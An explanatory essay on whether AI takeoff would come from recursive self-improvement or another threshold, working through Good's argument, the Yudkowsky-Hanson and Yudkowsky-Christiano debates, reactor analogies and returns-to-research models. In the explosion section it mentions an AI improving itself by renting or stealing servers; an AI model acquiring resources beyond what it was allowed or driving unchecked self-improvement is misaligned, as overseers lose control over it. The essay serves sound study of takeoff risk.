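# Recursive Self-Improvement and Other Candidate Thresholds in the Emergence of General Intelligence

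## The question and the terms it needs

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world suddenly, within months or a few years, but they disagree about what would make the change sudden. One view is that the turning point comes when AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Another is that it comes at a different threshold, perhaps one like the threshold our ancestors crossed, without redesigning their brains, on the way from living much like other African apes to farming, writing and landing on the moon.

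Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that humans made all their compounding gains from agriculture, science and computers without any means of enlarging their brains, speeding up their neurons or rewriting the low-level algorithms of their neural circuits. A machine that could do those things, the argument goes, should grow much faster than humanity did. But humans transformed the planet without improving their brains in these ways, so an AI might not need to improve itself to do something comparable.

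The disagreement affects which signs of change people should watch for. Someone who expects the change to come from AI research should track how much of that research AI systems do and how much they speed it up. If the change depends on a different threshold, those figures could stay reassuringly flat until it is crossed. The question is also current. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, judges that productivity gains from automated AI research are not yet large enough to set off runaway progress, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

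### Terms

General intelligence is a mind's ability to learn and solve problems in domains its formation did not prepare it for. Humans have this ability, since natural selection formed their minds among foragers and some people now do topology. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else lacks it. The generality threshold, if there is one, is the point at which a mind acquires this ability. Generality might instead come in degrees, with no special point along the way.

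A threshold is a point at which a small further change in a cause produces a large change in its effect. The cause can change gradually. For example, adding a few more bricks of the same uranium to a pile can start a runaway reaction. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, however long that takes.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement makes the next easier to find. Suppose an AI system writes faster training code. Its successor is then faster to train, and if the successor also writes better training code than its predecessor did, the process has completed one cycle. An AI system that only makes an accounts department more efficient is not part of this process. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Yudkowsky's 2001 writing, which already required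 the system's capacity to improve to grow, not just its score on some task.

The word "self" in "recursive self-improvement" can mislead people, because the loop need not involve a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that it can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, humans, automated tests and computers. The paper also cautions that a growing share of AI labour in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of self-improvement. Usage also varies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) applies the term to cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and to cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

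Recursive self-improvement has already begun under that broad definition, so its existence alone cannot be the threshold under debate. The self-improvement threshold is the point at which the gains from AI-driven AI research are large enough to sustain or accelerate progress without growth in human effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring progress to accelerate without growth in computing power either. It also notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research, which makes the distance to either threshold hard to estimate.

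An intelligence explosion might follow. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Yudkowsky distinguishes it from a general economic speed-up, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson as an example. In that model, an economy that can copy human-equivalent workers as software doubles in size within months, even though nothing in it is smarter than a person. The world could therefore change very fast without any mind crossing a threshold in ability.

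### A jump in level and a change in rate

People use "sudden" to describe both a jump in level, where ability itself rises abruptly, and a change in rate, where ability abruptly starts growing faster without jumping at that moment.

Suppose an AI developer's best system scores 100 on a hypothetical index and gains 10 points a month until month 6. In one case, the developer then finds a missing part that adds 60 points overnight, after which progress continues at 10 points a month. In the other, the score does not jump, but the system starts gaining 40 points a month.

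| Month | No event | Jump in level | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6, just before | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 6, just after | 160 | 220 | 160 |
| 7 | 170 | 230 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 240 | 240 |
| 12 | 220 | 280 | 400 |

The jump adds six months of ordinary progress at once, and its lead over the "no event" column then stays at 60 points. The change in rate adds nothing at first, but its score matches the jump's after two months and is 120 points higher by the end of the year. A tester who ran the same examination just before and just after month 6 would detect the jump but not the change in rate.

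A self-improvement loop most naturally produces a change in rate. This change would be stronger than the table shows, because the rate would keep rising as long as each improvement helped to find the next. Adding a missing part most naturally produces a jump in level, which may also lead to a faster rate if the ability that jumps includes skill at AI research.

How often we measure also matters. A tester who measured only at months 0 and 12 would see scores of 100 and 400, and could not tell whether the score had jumped or started climbing faster. Archaeologists have roughly the same problem with human prehistory, where the gaps between finds can run to thousands of years.

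### From Good's argument to a list of thresholds

The idea that machines might overtake humans quickly is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), starts with Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser finds an early version of the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1959 paper by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs.

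Good's best-known argument for an intelligence explosion is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

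That such a machine "could design better machines" follows almost directly from the definition. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is weaker, because it requires each better machine to make a further improvement at least as significant, and he offered no reason why the gains should hold up. For Yudkowsky, the open quantitative problem is whether reinvesting cognitive improvements in further improvement gives sustained returns. Good also starts from a machine already better than everyone at everything. If he was right, such a machine is sufficient for very fast progress, but that leaves open what happens on the way to it and whether a weaker machine would be enough.

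In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a further small percentage increase in cost would reach "the level of the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had.

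That passage contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a machine designs its successor. The second is that, before any machine has designed anything, a little more money turns the machine equivalent of an ordinary infant into the equivalent of a Newton. If the second holds, a developer might go from unremarkable machines to extraordinary ones without self-improvement. Good guessed 1978 for all this, and allowed that machines might hit a ceiling well short of it, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. The missed dates do little to discredit the mechanism, but they suggest that the mechanism alone gives almost no basis for predicting timing.

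Yudkowsky separated the two claims in 2008, in a long blog debate with Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change like the agricultural or industrial revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and each invention gives the next inventor a place to start. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", an extremely rapid one. In his essay "Hard Takeoff", later a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he called recursive self-improvement the biggest and most interesting factor behind a hard takeoff, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He noted that the arrival of human intelligence was a break with the past even without recursive self-improvement.

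The essay gives four other factors. An AI might suddenly gain far more computing power. Computers might already have much more speed than anyone knows how to use for thinking, so that the right method would have a large unused resource to draw on (an overhang). An AI might come to understand the theory of AI as human researchers do. Finally, in Yudkowsky's reading, the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has its own critical threshold, as when adding the last gear makes a machine far more powerful.

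He hedged that last suggestion more than its later reputation implies. Humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately for millions of years, which is enough time for a series of adaptations rather than one final, key adaptation. On the other hand, the gross anatomy of the two brains has not diverged very much, and human artefacts became more sophisticated rather quickly some tens of thousands of years ago. He also granted that none of this might apply to machines that programmers build. The human case therefore entered the debate as a weak hint, and people still dispute whether it is even that.

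The list of possible thresholds has since grown, but it hasn't become more precise. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which answers "Probably." The page suggests that humans may have crossed a threshold through communication, the grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worth having, or something nobody has thought of. Or they may have needed a mixture of abilities, each good enough for the whole to work. For AI, the page adds better long-term memory and continuous learning, and a feedback loop in which AIs build smarter AIs. It also allows that any of a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing one. It notes that language and science may have transformed human life without being thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge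 of both from the outset.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where any of these thresholds lie. They accept that progress can look smooth, citing the roughly exponential curve that the research organisation METR has found in the length of task AI systems can complete, but reply that a smooth cause can still have an abrupt effect. That is correct, and it is a good reason not to take comfort from the curve alone. The argument is much weaker as a forecast, because a threshold with no known location is compatible with almost any observation short of a finished takeoff. Smooth progress so far can therefore neither confirm nor refute such a threshold.

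Some evidence counts against one item on the list, the page's suggestion that a model three or four times larger might be enough, by analogy with the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. A note on the If Anyone Builds It page says that OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (the GPT-4 figure is an unofficial estimate). That is five quadruplings. If one were enough, the break should have appeared already, unless the models started well below the chimpanzee's level. The book's main thesis doesn't depend on any of this. The book argues that superintelligent AI would be lethal whether it arrived quickly or slowly, and it uses thresholds to argue that people should act early.

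### Four candidates

Most of these proposals reduce to four mechanisms. The first is a self-sustaining research loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems well enough that progress continues or accelerates even if human effort doesn't grow. The second is a change like the one our ancestors went through, in which AI systems acquire either what changed in individual brains or what changed in culture, namely a group's ability to build up more knowledge over generations than any one member could invent. The third is a missing component. AI systems already have nearly everything that general intelligence requires, and one addition, such as durable memory, makes the rest work together. The fourth is a steady rise in ability that has an abrupt effect on the world when it passes the level that some valuable task demands.

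The four mechanisms can combine. Good's 1962 essay already combined a last step in ability that took few resources with the self-improvement loop it made possible. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky expected the loop to close fully only once an AI was smart enough to do AI theory, so a threshold in understanding would trigger one in self-improvement. A more mundane combination could begin with developers giving research agents a working long-term memory. The agents' error rate, which had been falling slowly for years, would then drop below the point at which a week-long experiment usually succeeds, and AI research would start to speed up. Three of the four mechanisms would have played a part, and an observer who credited only one would misjudge how to bring the change about again or how to prevent it.

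## How a self-improvement loop becomes self-sustaining

In a research loop where AI systems improve AI systems, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each event causes some number of further events of the same kind, and that number determines whether the process dies out or grows. Yudkowsky therefore opens his discussion of the intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in 1942. He uses the reactor as a simple process to understand before a complicated one, and adds that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy.

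### The Chicago reactor

The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. Adding bricks raised k because neutrons had more chances to hit an atom before leaving the pile. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so while laying the 57th, the team inserted wooden rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium foil.

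They then drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and settled at a new height. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or a rise of roughly 16,000-fold.

At that value a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, so the speed depended on how long each round lasted, known as the generation time. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave the splitting atom at once. About 0.6% are delayed, because they come from fission products that break down later. Counting prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as the delayed ones arrived. The Chicago pile took two minutes to double. By Yudkowsky's figures, a pile with a k of 1.0006 from prompt neutrons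 alone would have doubled every tenth of a second, which in theory is 1,200 doublings in the same two minutes.

Fermi could work safely because he understood neutrons and uranium well enough to know roughly where the threshold was. The readings alone would have misled him, since the neutron level had flattened out after every earlier pull of the control rod. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands the difficulty of improving a thinking machine comparably well, so he hopes only for rough answers about whether self-improvement would run away.

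### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to in the next round. Yudkowsky sketches what the world might look like at three values of k.

Self-improvement fizzles out when k is below 1. This is expected because many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that invests work w in itself gets back only log(w), and reinvesting that return barely helps. If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms), and endless reinvestment raises it to only 6.915. In this world, engineers could build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million such machines would achieve little more than one, and it would be cheaper to hire people.

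With k slightly above 1, AI progress resembles economic growth, which has been roughly exponential for many decades. AI systems start by doing a small share of the world's mental work, and the growth rate rises as their share does. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though without Hanson's confirmation. Growth would still be fast, since the economy in Hanson's model doubles within months.

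An explosion needs k well above 1 and short rounds. In a nuclear weapon k might be about 2.3, so ten rounds multiply the neutrons about 4,000 times. The AI counterpart of a prompt neutron is an improvement that the system can immediately use to make further improvements, such as by rewriting its software or by renting or stealing more servers. An improvement that must wait for someone to build a chip factory is more like a delayed neutron.

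Yudkowsky warns that the spectrum these cases lie on combines several independent quantities into one. For example, a loop can have a high k but slow rounds, or a k barely above 1 but very fast rounds.

### What an improvement is worth below the threshold

Even a loop that cannot sustain itself (k < 1) adds to the effect of an initial improvement. One improvement leads to k more in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on, so its total effect is T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. Everything after the initial 1 is k times the whole series, so T = 1 + kT, which rearranges to T = 1/(1−k).

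| k | Total effect of one improvement | Rounds needed for 99% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |

The same sum explains the steps on Fermi's chart. Stray neutrons kept entering the pile, the pile multiplied each of them by 1/(1−k), and each pull of the rod raised that multiple. An AI company in the same position would get ten or even a hundred improvements for each one its human staff contributed, but its loop would still be below the threshold and depend on the staff.

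The last column of the table shows that, close to the threshold, a single improvement continues to have effects for hundreds of rounds. During that time, an observer would struggle to tell whether the loop was going to level off.

### The gap between 0.999 and 1.001

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued in a 2018 essay that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. He took this as a reason to expect gradual change. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that even in simple models of a feedback loop, multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce hugely different results.

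We can check this. Starting from one improvement, the cumulative number after n rounds is (1−kⁿ)/(1−k).

| Rounds | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 | Time if a round takes a month | Time if a round takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 | 8 years | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 | 83 years | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million | 833 years | 14 months |

Yudkowsky is right that the gap becomes enormous, but it takes about a thousand rounds to become noticeable. If a round takes a month, the two loops will have produced 113 and 127 improvements after ten years, which is too small a difference to call a threshold. If a round takes an hour, the difference becomes large enough to transform the world in little more than a year. Whether the gap matters therefore depends on the generation time as well as on k.

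The essay *Why AI may not foom* had already raised this objection to an earlier version of the comparison, in which Yudkowsky used the values 0.9994 and 1.0006. The reactor's output doubled in two minutes because neutrons are quick, and there is no reason to expect AI research to be as fast. The essay also questions whether insights die out or multiply as neutrons do. An AI that has run out of quick ideas could still make progress through a slower, more exhaustive search. This seems a fair criticism of k as a model of research, because a neutron exists only if something released it, while AI researchers keep working whether or not last month's work made them any better.

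### When discoveries get harder

A constant k also leaves out the tendency for easy discoveries to come first. The research organisation Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that could do all AI research themselves. Its toy model weighs the growing difficulty of discoveries against the growing number of AI researchers.

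In the model, a fixed stock of computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, an infinite series of doublings fits into 8 months. Progress neither slows nor speeds up when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers has doubled too.

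Forethought summarises this with the returns parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The value of r is about 0.63 in the slowing example, about 1.7 in the accelerating one, and 1 on the dividing line.

To turn this into a growth equation, let S be the level of the software and R all the research effort so far. By the definition of r, S grows in proportion to R^r, so R grows in proportion to S^(1/r). A 1% rise in R therefore produces roughly an r% rise in S:

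dS/dt = r · (S/R) · dR/dt

The last term, dR/dt, is the research effort going in at the moment. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so effort is proportional to S. Substituting that, and S^(1/r) for R, and gathering the constants into a single number m, gives

dS/dt = m · S · S^(−1/r) · S = m · S^φ, where φ = 2 − 1/r

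When r is 1, φ is 1 and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, so is φ, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. The following results use three nearby values of φ, with S starting at 1 and m at 0.5 a year.

| Year | φ = 0.8 (r ≈ 0.83) | φ = 1 (r = 1) | φ = 1.2 (r = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 8 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | unbounded |

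(The formulas behind the columns are (1 + 0.1t)⁵, e^(0.5t) and 1/(1 − 0.1t)⁵, where t is the time in years.)

All three runs start at the same growth rate, and after two years the highest is only about a quarter above the lowest. Measurements of AI software are far too imprecise for that difference to be easy to see. Looking up r would not help either, because Forethought's best guess with hardware held constant is roughly 0.5 to 2, a range that includes every column of the table.

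In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a loop which feeds its output back into itself should either peter out or explode, because a gradual takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. This is nearly correct given unlimited time, since only φ = 1 keeps the growth rate steady forever, but not over a decade. The run with φ = 0.8 multiplies software 32 times in ten years without petering out or exploding. A smaller m would make any of the three runs look gradual for longer.

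The word "fizzle" can also mislead by understating how much a slowing loop can improve. Forethought works through a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, so the first five last about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together they produce a thirtyfold improvement in under a year.

Exponential growth can be very slow. *Why AI may not foom* describes a scenario in which, in 2080, after 80 years of research, a machine matches the world's AI researchers put together. It then adds one year's worth of research a year, or a little over 1% of the total so far, and the essay puts its doubling time at 58 years. The doubling time is this long largely because the essay measures software in years of research, which assumes that every year adds the same amount. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software currently doubles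 about every six months. On that measure, a machine that matched all the human researchers would also double its efficiency in about six months.

### Fixed computing power raises the bar

The equation assumed that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They probably don't if they have to share the same computers for their experiments. Some of them will also duplicate each other's work, and some parts of the job may not speed up at all. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a programmer who spends 5% of the day looking through code. A perfect tool for that task would make the programmer only about 5% faster.

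Suppose research effort grows as S^α, with α between 0 and 1. The same substitution as before gives φ = 1 + α − 1/r, so growth accelerates (φ > 1) only if α · r > 1. If α is 0.5, r has to be above 2. The run that went to infinity at year 10 had an r of 1.25, and lowering its α from 1 to 0.7 reduces φ from 1.2 to 0.9. Software then reaches 58 times its starting level at year 10, and its growth rate is falling.

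How low α is depends on how improvements change the computing power that experiments need. If better software halves the computing power needed both to run an AI researcher and to train a test model, researchers and experiments both double and α stays near 1. Forethought notes that OpenAI could predict some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can reveal a lot about larger models. But human researchers have had more computing power every year, and each new scale may have brought new easy discoveries. With a fixed stock of computers, those discoveries would run out and r would fall. Forethought accounts for both effects by lowering r, and regards the question as open. Keeping α separate makes it easier to see that a loop can fail either because ideas run out or because researchers lack the computing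 power to test them.

Ord derives an exponent of the same form from Charles Jones's model of economic growth, in which researchers get in each other's way and new ideas become harder to find. (He calls the exponent r, which is not the r used here.) He also notes that S measures efficiency in such models, so these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour without any researcher becoming more intelligent. He takes that as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

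### Why infinite growth needs vanishing rounds

The "unbounded" entry in the table means a vertical asymptote, a date by which S passes every finite level. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Physicists usually treat an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model omits must take over first, and he suggests reading these models the same way. In his August 2026 paper, he asks what it would take for growth even to head towards such a date.

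In a smooth model, the time a small gain dS takes is dS divided by the current growth per year, and there is an asymptote if these times, added up out to infinite S, have a finite sum. For dS/dt = m · S^φ, the sum is finite whenever φ is above 1. It equals 1/(m(φ − 1)), which is 10 years for the run in the table.

If dS/dt = S · log(S), S eventually grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord suggests that the factor S could come from the number of researchers, and log(S) from each researcher's productivity, which rises slowly with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In smooth models, though, such equations occupy a narrow range between exponential growth and growth with a vertical asymptote.

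That strip widens once the model includes the time each round takes. Suppose a system improves once a month, and each improvement adds the square of its current level, A². Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at the end of the first month, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version grows extremely fast but can't reach infinity, because by any given date it has completed a finite number of rounds, each of which added a finite amount.

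Reaching infinity in a finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds in that time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on satisfy it because they add up to 2 years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. The level also has to grow without bound, but adding 1 each round is enough. If the rounds shrink too slowly, the level cannot reach infinity in a finite time, even with gains vastly larger than in the example with A².

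An old thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, meets both conditions. AI researchers take over the job of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling makes them twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed has risen only 64-fold by year 4. But it continues to double every month, and a year later it is about 260,000 times the starting level.

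Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, while developing a better way of training models takes months. Agents can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but that loop probably runs out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Forethought is less concerned about training times. If a two-month training run becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could make the next run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a bigger model, and it could repeat this each time. Forethought concludes that training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. The two positions are fairly compatible, because a loop can accelerate through many rounds before it reaches a minimum.

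Ord considers an explosion in phases plausible. Growth starts out exponential, at human speed, and becomes faster than exponential as automation shortens the rounds of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then flattens out as the systems approach some ceiling. On this account, a strong loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

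Rising growth rates are therefore weaker evidence of an approaching asymptote than they look. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual smooth models would suggest an asymptote. Ord shows that this pattern needn't lead to one, and that no finite run of measurements can establish whether it will, because the answer depends on the whole future course of the loop. He would like AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that some measures can reach infinity harmlessly. For example, the average time between a system's failures becomes infinite when it stops failing at a particular kind of task, but this may be poor evidence of its other abilities.

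All this removes the asymptote, but the process can still be fast. In the example above, it would matter little to someone living through monthly doublings that the growth was only exponential. Ord stresses that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Mediocre before great

Christiano accepted that AI progress could become very fast. In the 2021 exchange, he described a point at which AI makes humans and AI systems together twice as good at further AI research. Doubling research speed again might then take six months, the next doubling three months, and so on. If that series continued, all of these later doublings would fit into a year. Before that, he expected AI's contribution to research to overtake the human contribution when the two were about equally fast. At that stage, he expected AI to need roughly a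 year, not a few weeks, to become twice as useful.

Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. Humans took about ten thousand years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is an instant by the standards of evolution. He thought the equivalent for AI might be a month, or even an hour. He also found Christiano's milestone hard to pin down, and asked whether it would count if AI doubled the speed of everything except the journal editors. Christiano answered that he meant the total output of research, bottlenecks included. When Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this, Christiano proposed tracking how much less computing power a given task needs each year, or how much results improve with the same resources.

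The arithmetic can support both of them. Suppose a loop runs with no human contribution and produces 100 improvements in its first round, and k starts at 0.90 and rises by 0.01 each round.

| After round | k at that point | Improvements per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 57 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 87 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 338 |
| 40 | 1.30 | about 3,000 |

The loop crosses the threshold after ten rounds, when its output is at its lowest, with no visible sign that it has done so. Output takes more than ten further rounds to return to its starting level. If a round takes a month, Christiano's description fits, since there is over a year of mediocre self-improvement and plenty of time to notice the rise. Yudkowsky's description fits better if a round takes a day, because the whole table then covers less than six weeks.

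Christiano is right that a loop whose k rises gradually passes through a mediocre stage, and the total effects of 10 and 100 calculated earlier suggest that this stage would already be impressive. The models can't establish that k will rise gradually, so he relies on an economic argument: a slightly worse version of a valuable thing is usually easier to make, so someone makes it first. Yudkowsky's comparison of k = 0.999 with k = 1.001 establishes less than he wanted, because a loop that is still improving won't stay at either value for a thousand rounds. His case for a sudden change depends on very short rounds or a large jump in k.

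Christiano agreed that such a jump could happen. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. If a company kept its AI systems out of research for years and then let them in, k would jump from almost nothing to whatever its latest systems could support.

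## How close AI research is to sustaining itself

A research loop run by AI systems can sustain itself if r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is high enough, and if those systems can manage without a matching increase in computers. No AI system runs such a loop alone yet, so researchers have estimated both conditions from the record of human research. In 2026 AI companies also published a good deal of data on how much of their own research AI does.

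### Estimates of r from human research

When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is roughly software's growth rate divided by research effort's. In Forethought's crudest estimate, the median algorithm for large datasets has become about 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by around 7% a year, giving an r of about 4. Forethought rightly puts little trust in this figure, because jobs and degrees are a poor guide to how many people worked on those algorithms.

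The paper treats the estimate from image recognition as the more reliable one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the fall in the computing power needed to train an image recogniser with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch has made similar estimates for a few neighbouring fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
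|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Forethought then adjusts for what these figures leave out. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run multiply the earlier gains, which might double r. Counting new abilities, and not only more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Forethought's best guess is therefore about 1 to 4 for AI software as people develop it now. But computing power grew throughout the period the data cover, so Forethought lowers the guess to roughly 0.5 to 2 for a loop with fixed hardware. All of these adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough that it could change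 whether the estimate implies a loop that slows down or one that speeds up.

An r above 1 appears to have precedents. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

The AI estimates are also limited because they mostly concern the cost of training a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running one. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns on both. They also note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, so the effective r could be higher if AI systems become smarter as well as cheaper.

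The count of researchers is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models by counting papers on language processing, and got a central value even higher than for image recognition. But that count leaves out work in other fields that contributed to language models. The Transformer, the design behind most of them, uses residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only AI companies' research effort has the same problem, because those companies use ideas from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r.

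Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth. In natural logarithms, the company's spending on computing power grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while the efficiency of language models grew by 1.1, which means it tripled every year. Computing power takes about two thirds of the research budget, so the combined research effort grew by ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in effort gives an r of 1.1/1.15, just below 1.

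That figure still depends on both inputs growing. If computing power stays fixed and only AI labour grows, labour accounts for a third of the effort, and Ho and Whitfill divide all of their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1. Forethought's range of 1 to 4, divided by three instead of two, would run from 0.33 to 1.33, so only its top end would still support an explosion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much fixed hardware weakens the feedback loop.

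### Whether AI researchers can do without more computers

In Ho and Whitfill's formula, adding researchers always increases research effort, but by less than if computers were added too. Doubling the researchers while the computers stay the same raises research effort by 26%. But extra researchers might eventually add nothing, because they would all be waiting for their experiments to run.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input can replace another. Ho and Whitfill's formula has a σ of 1. Below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output, however plentiful the other becomes. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report, works through an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With labour and computing power weighted equally and computing power fixed, research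 speeds up by

(½ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and L is the factor by which labour has grown. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and what remains is a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). With a ρ of −0.2, that is 2⁵, or 32. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster than it is today, and could do no more.

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ.

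| ρ | σ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A company that multiplied its research labour by ten would have trouble telling which of the top three rows applied, although their ceilings range from about 6 to about 1,000. Experience so far can't show which ceiling is right unless someone measures σ very precisely.

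Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, from company behaviour. Computing power has become far cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more computing power per employee. Using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they found a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can replace computing power very easily.

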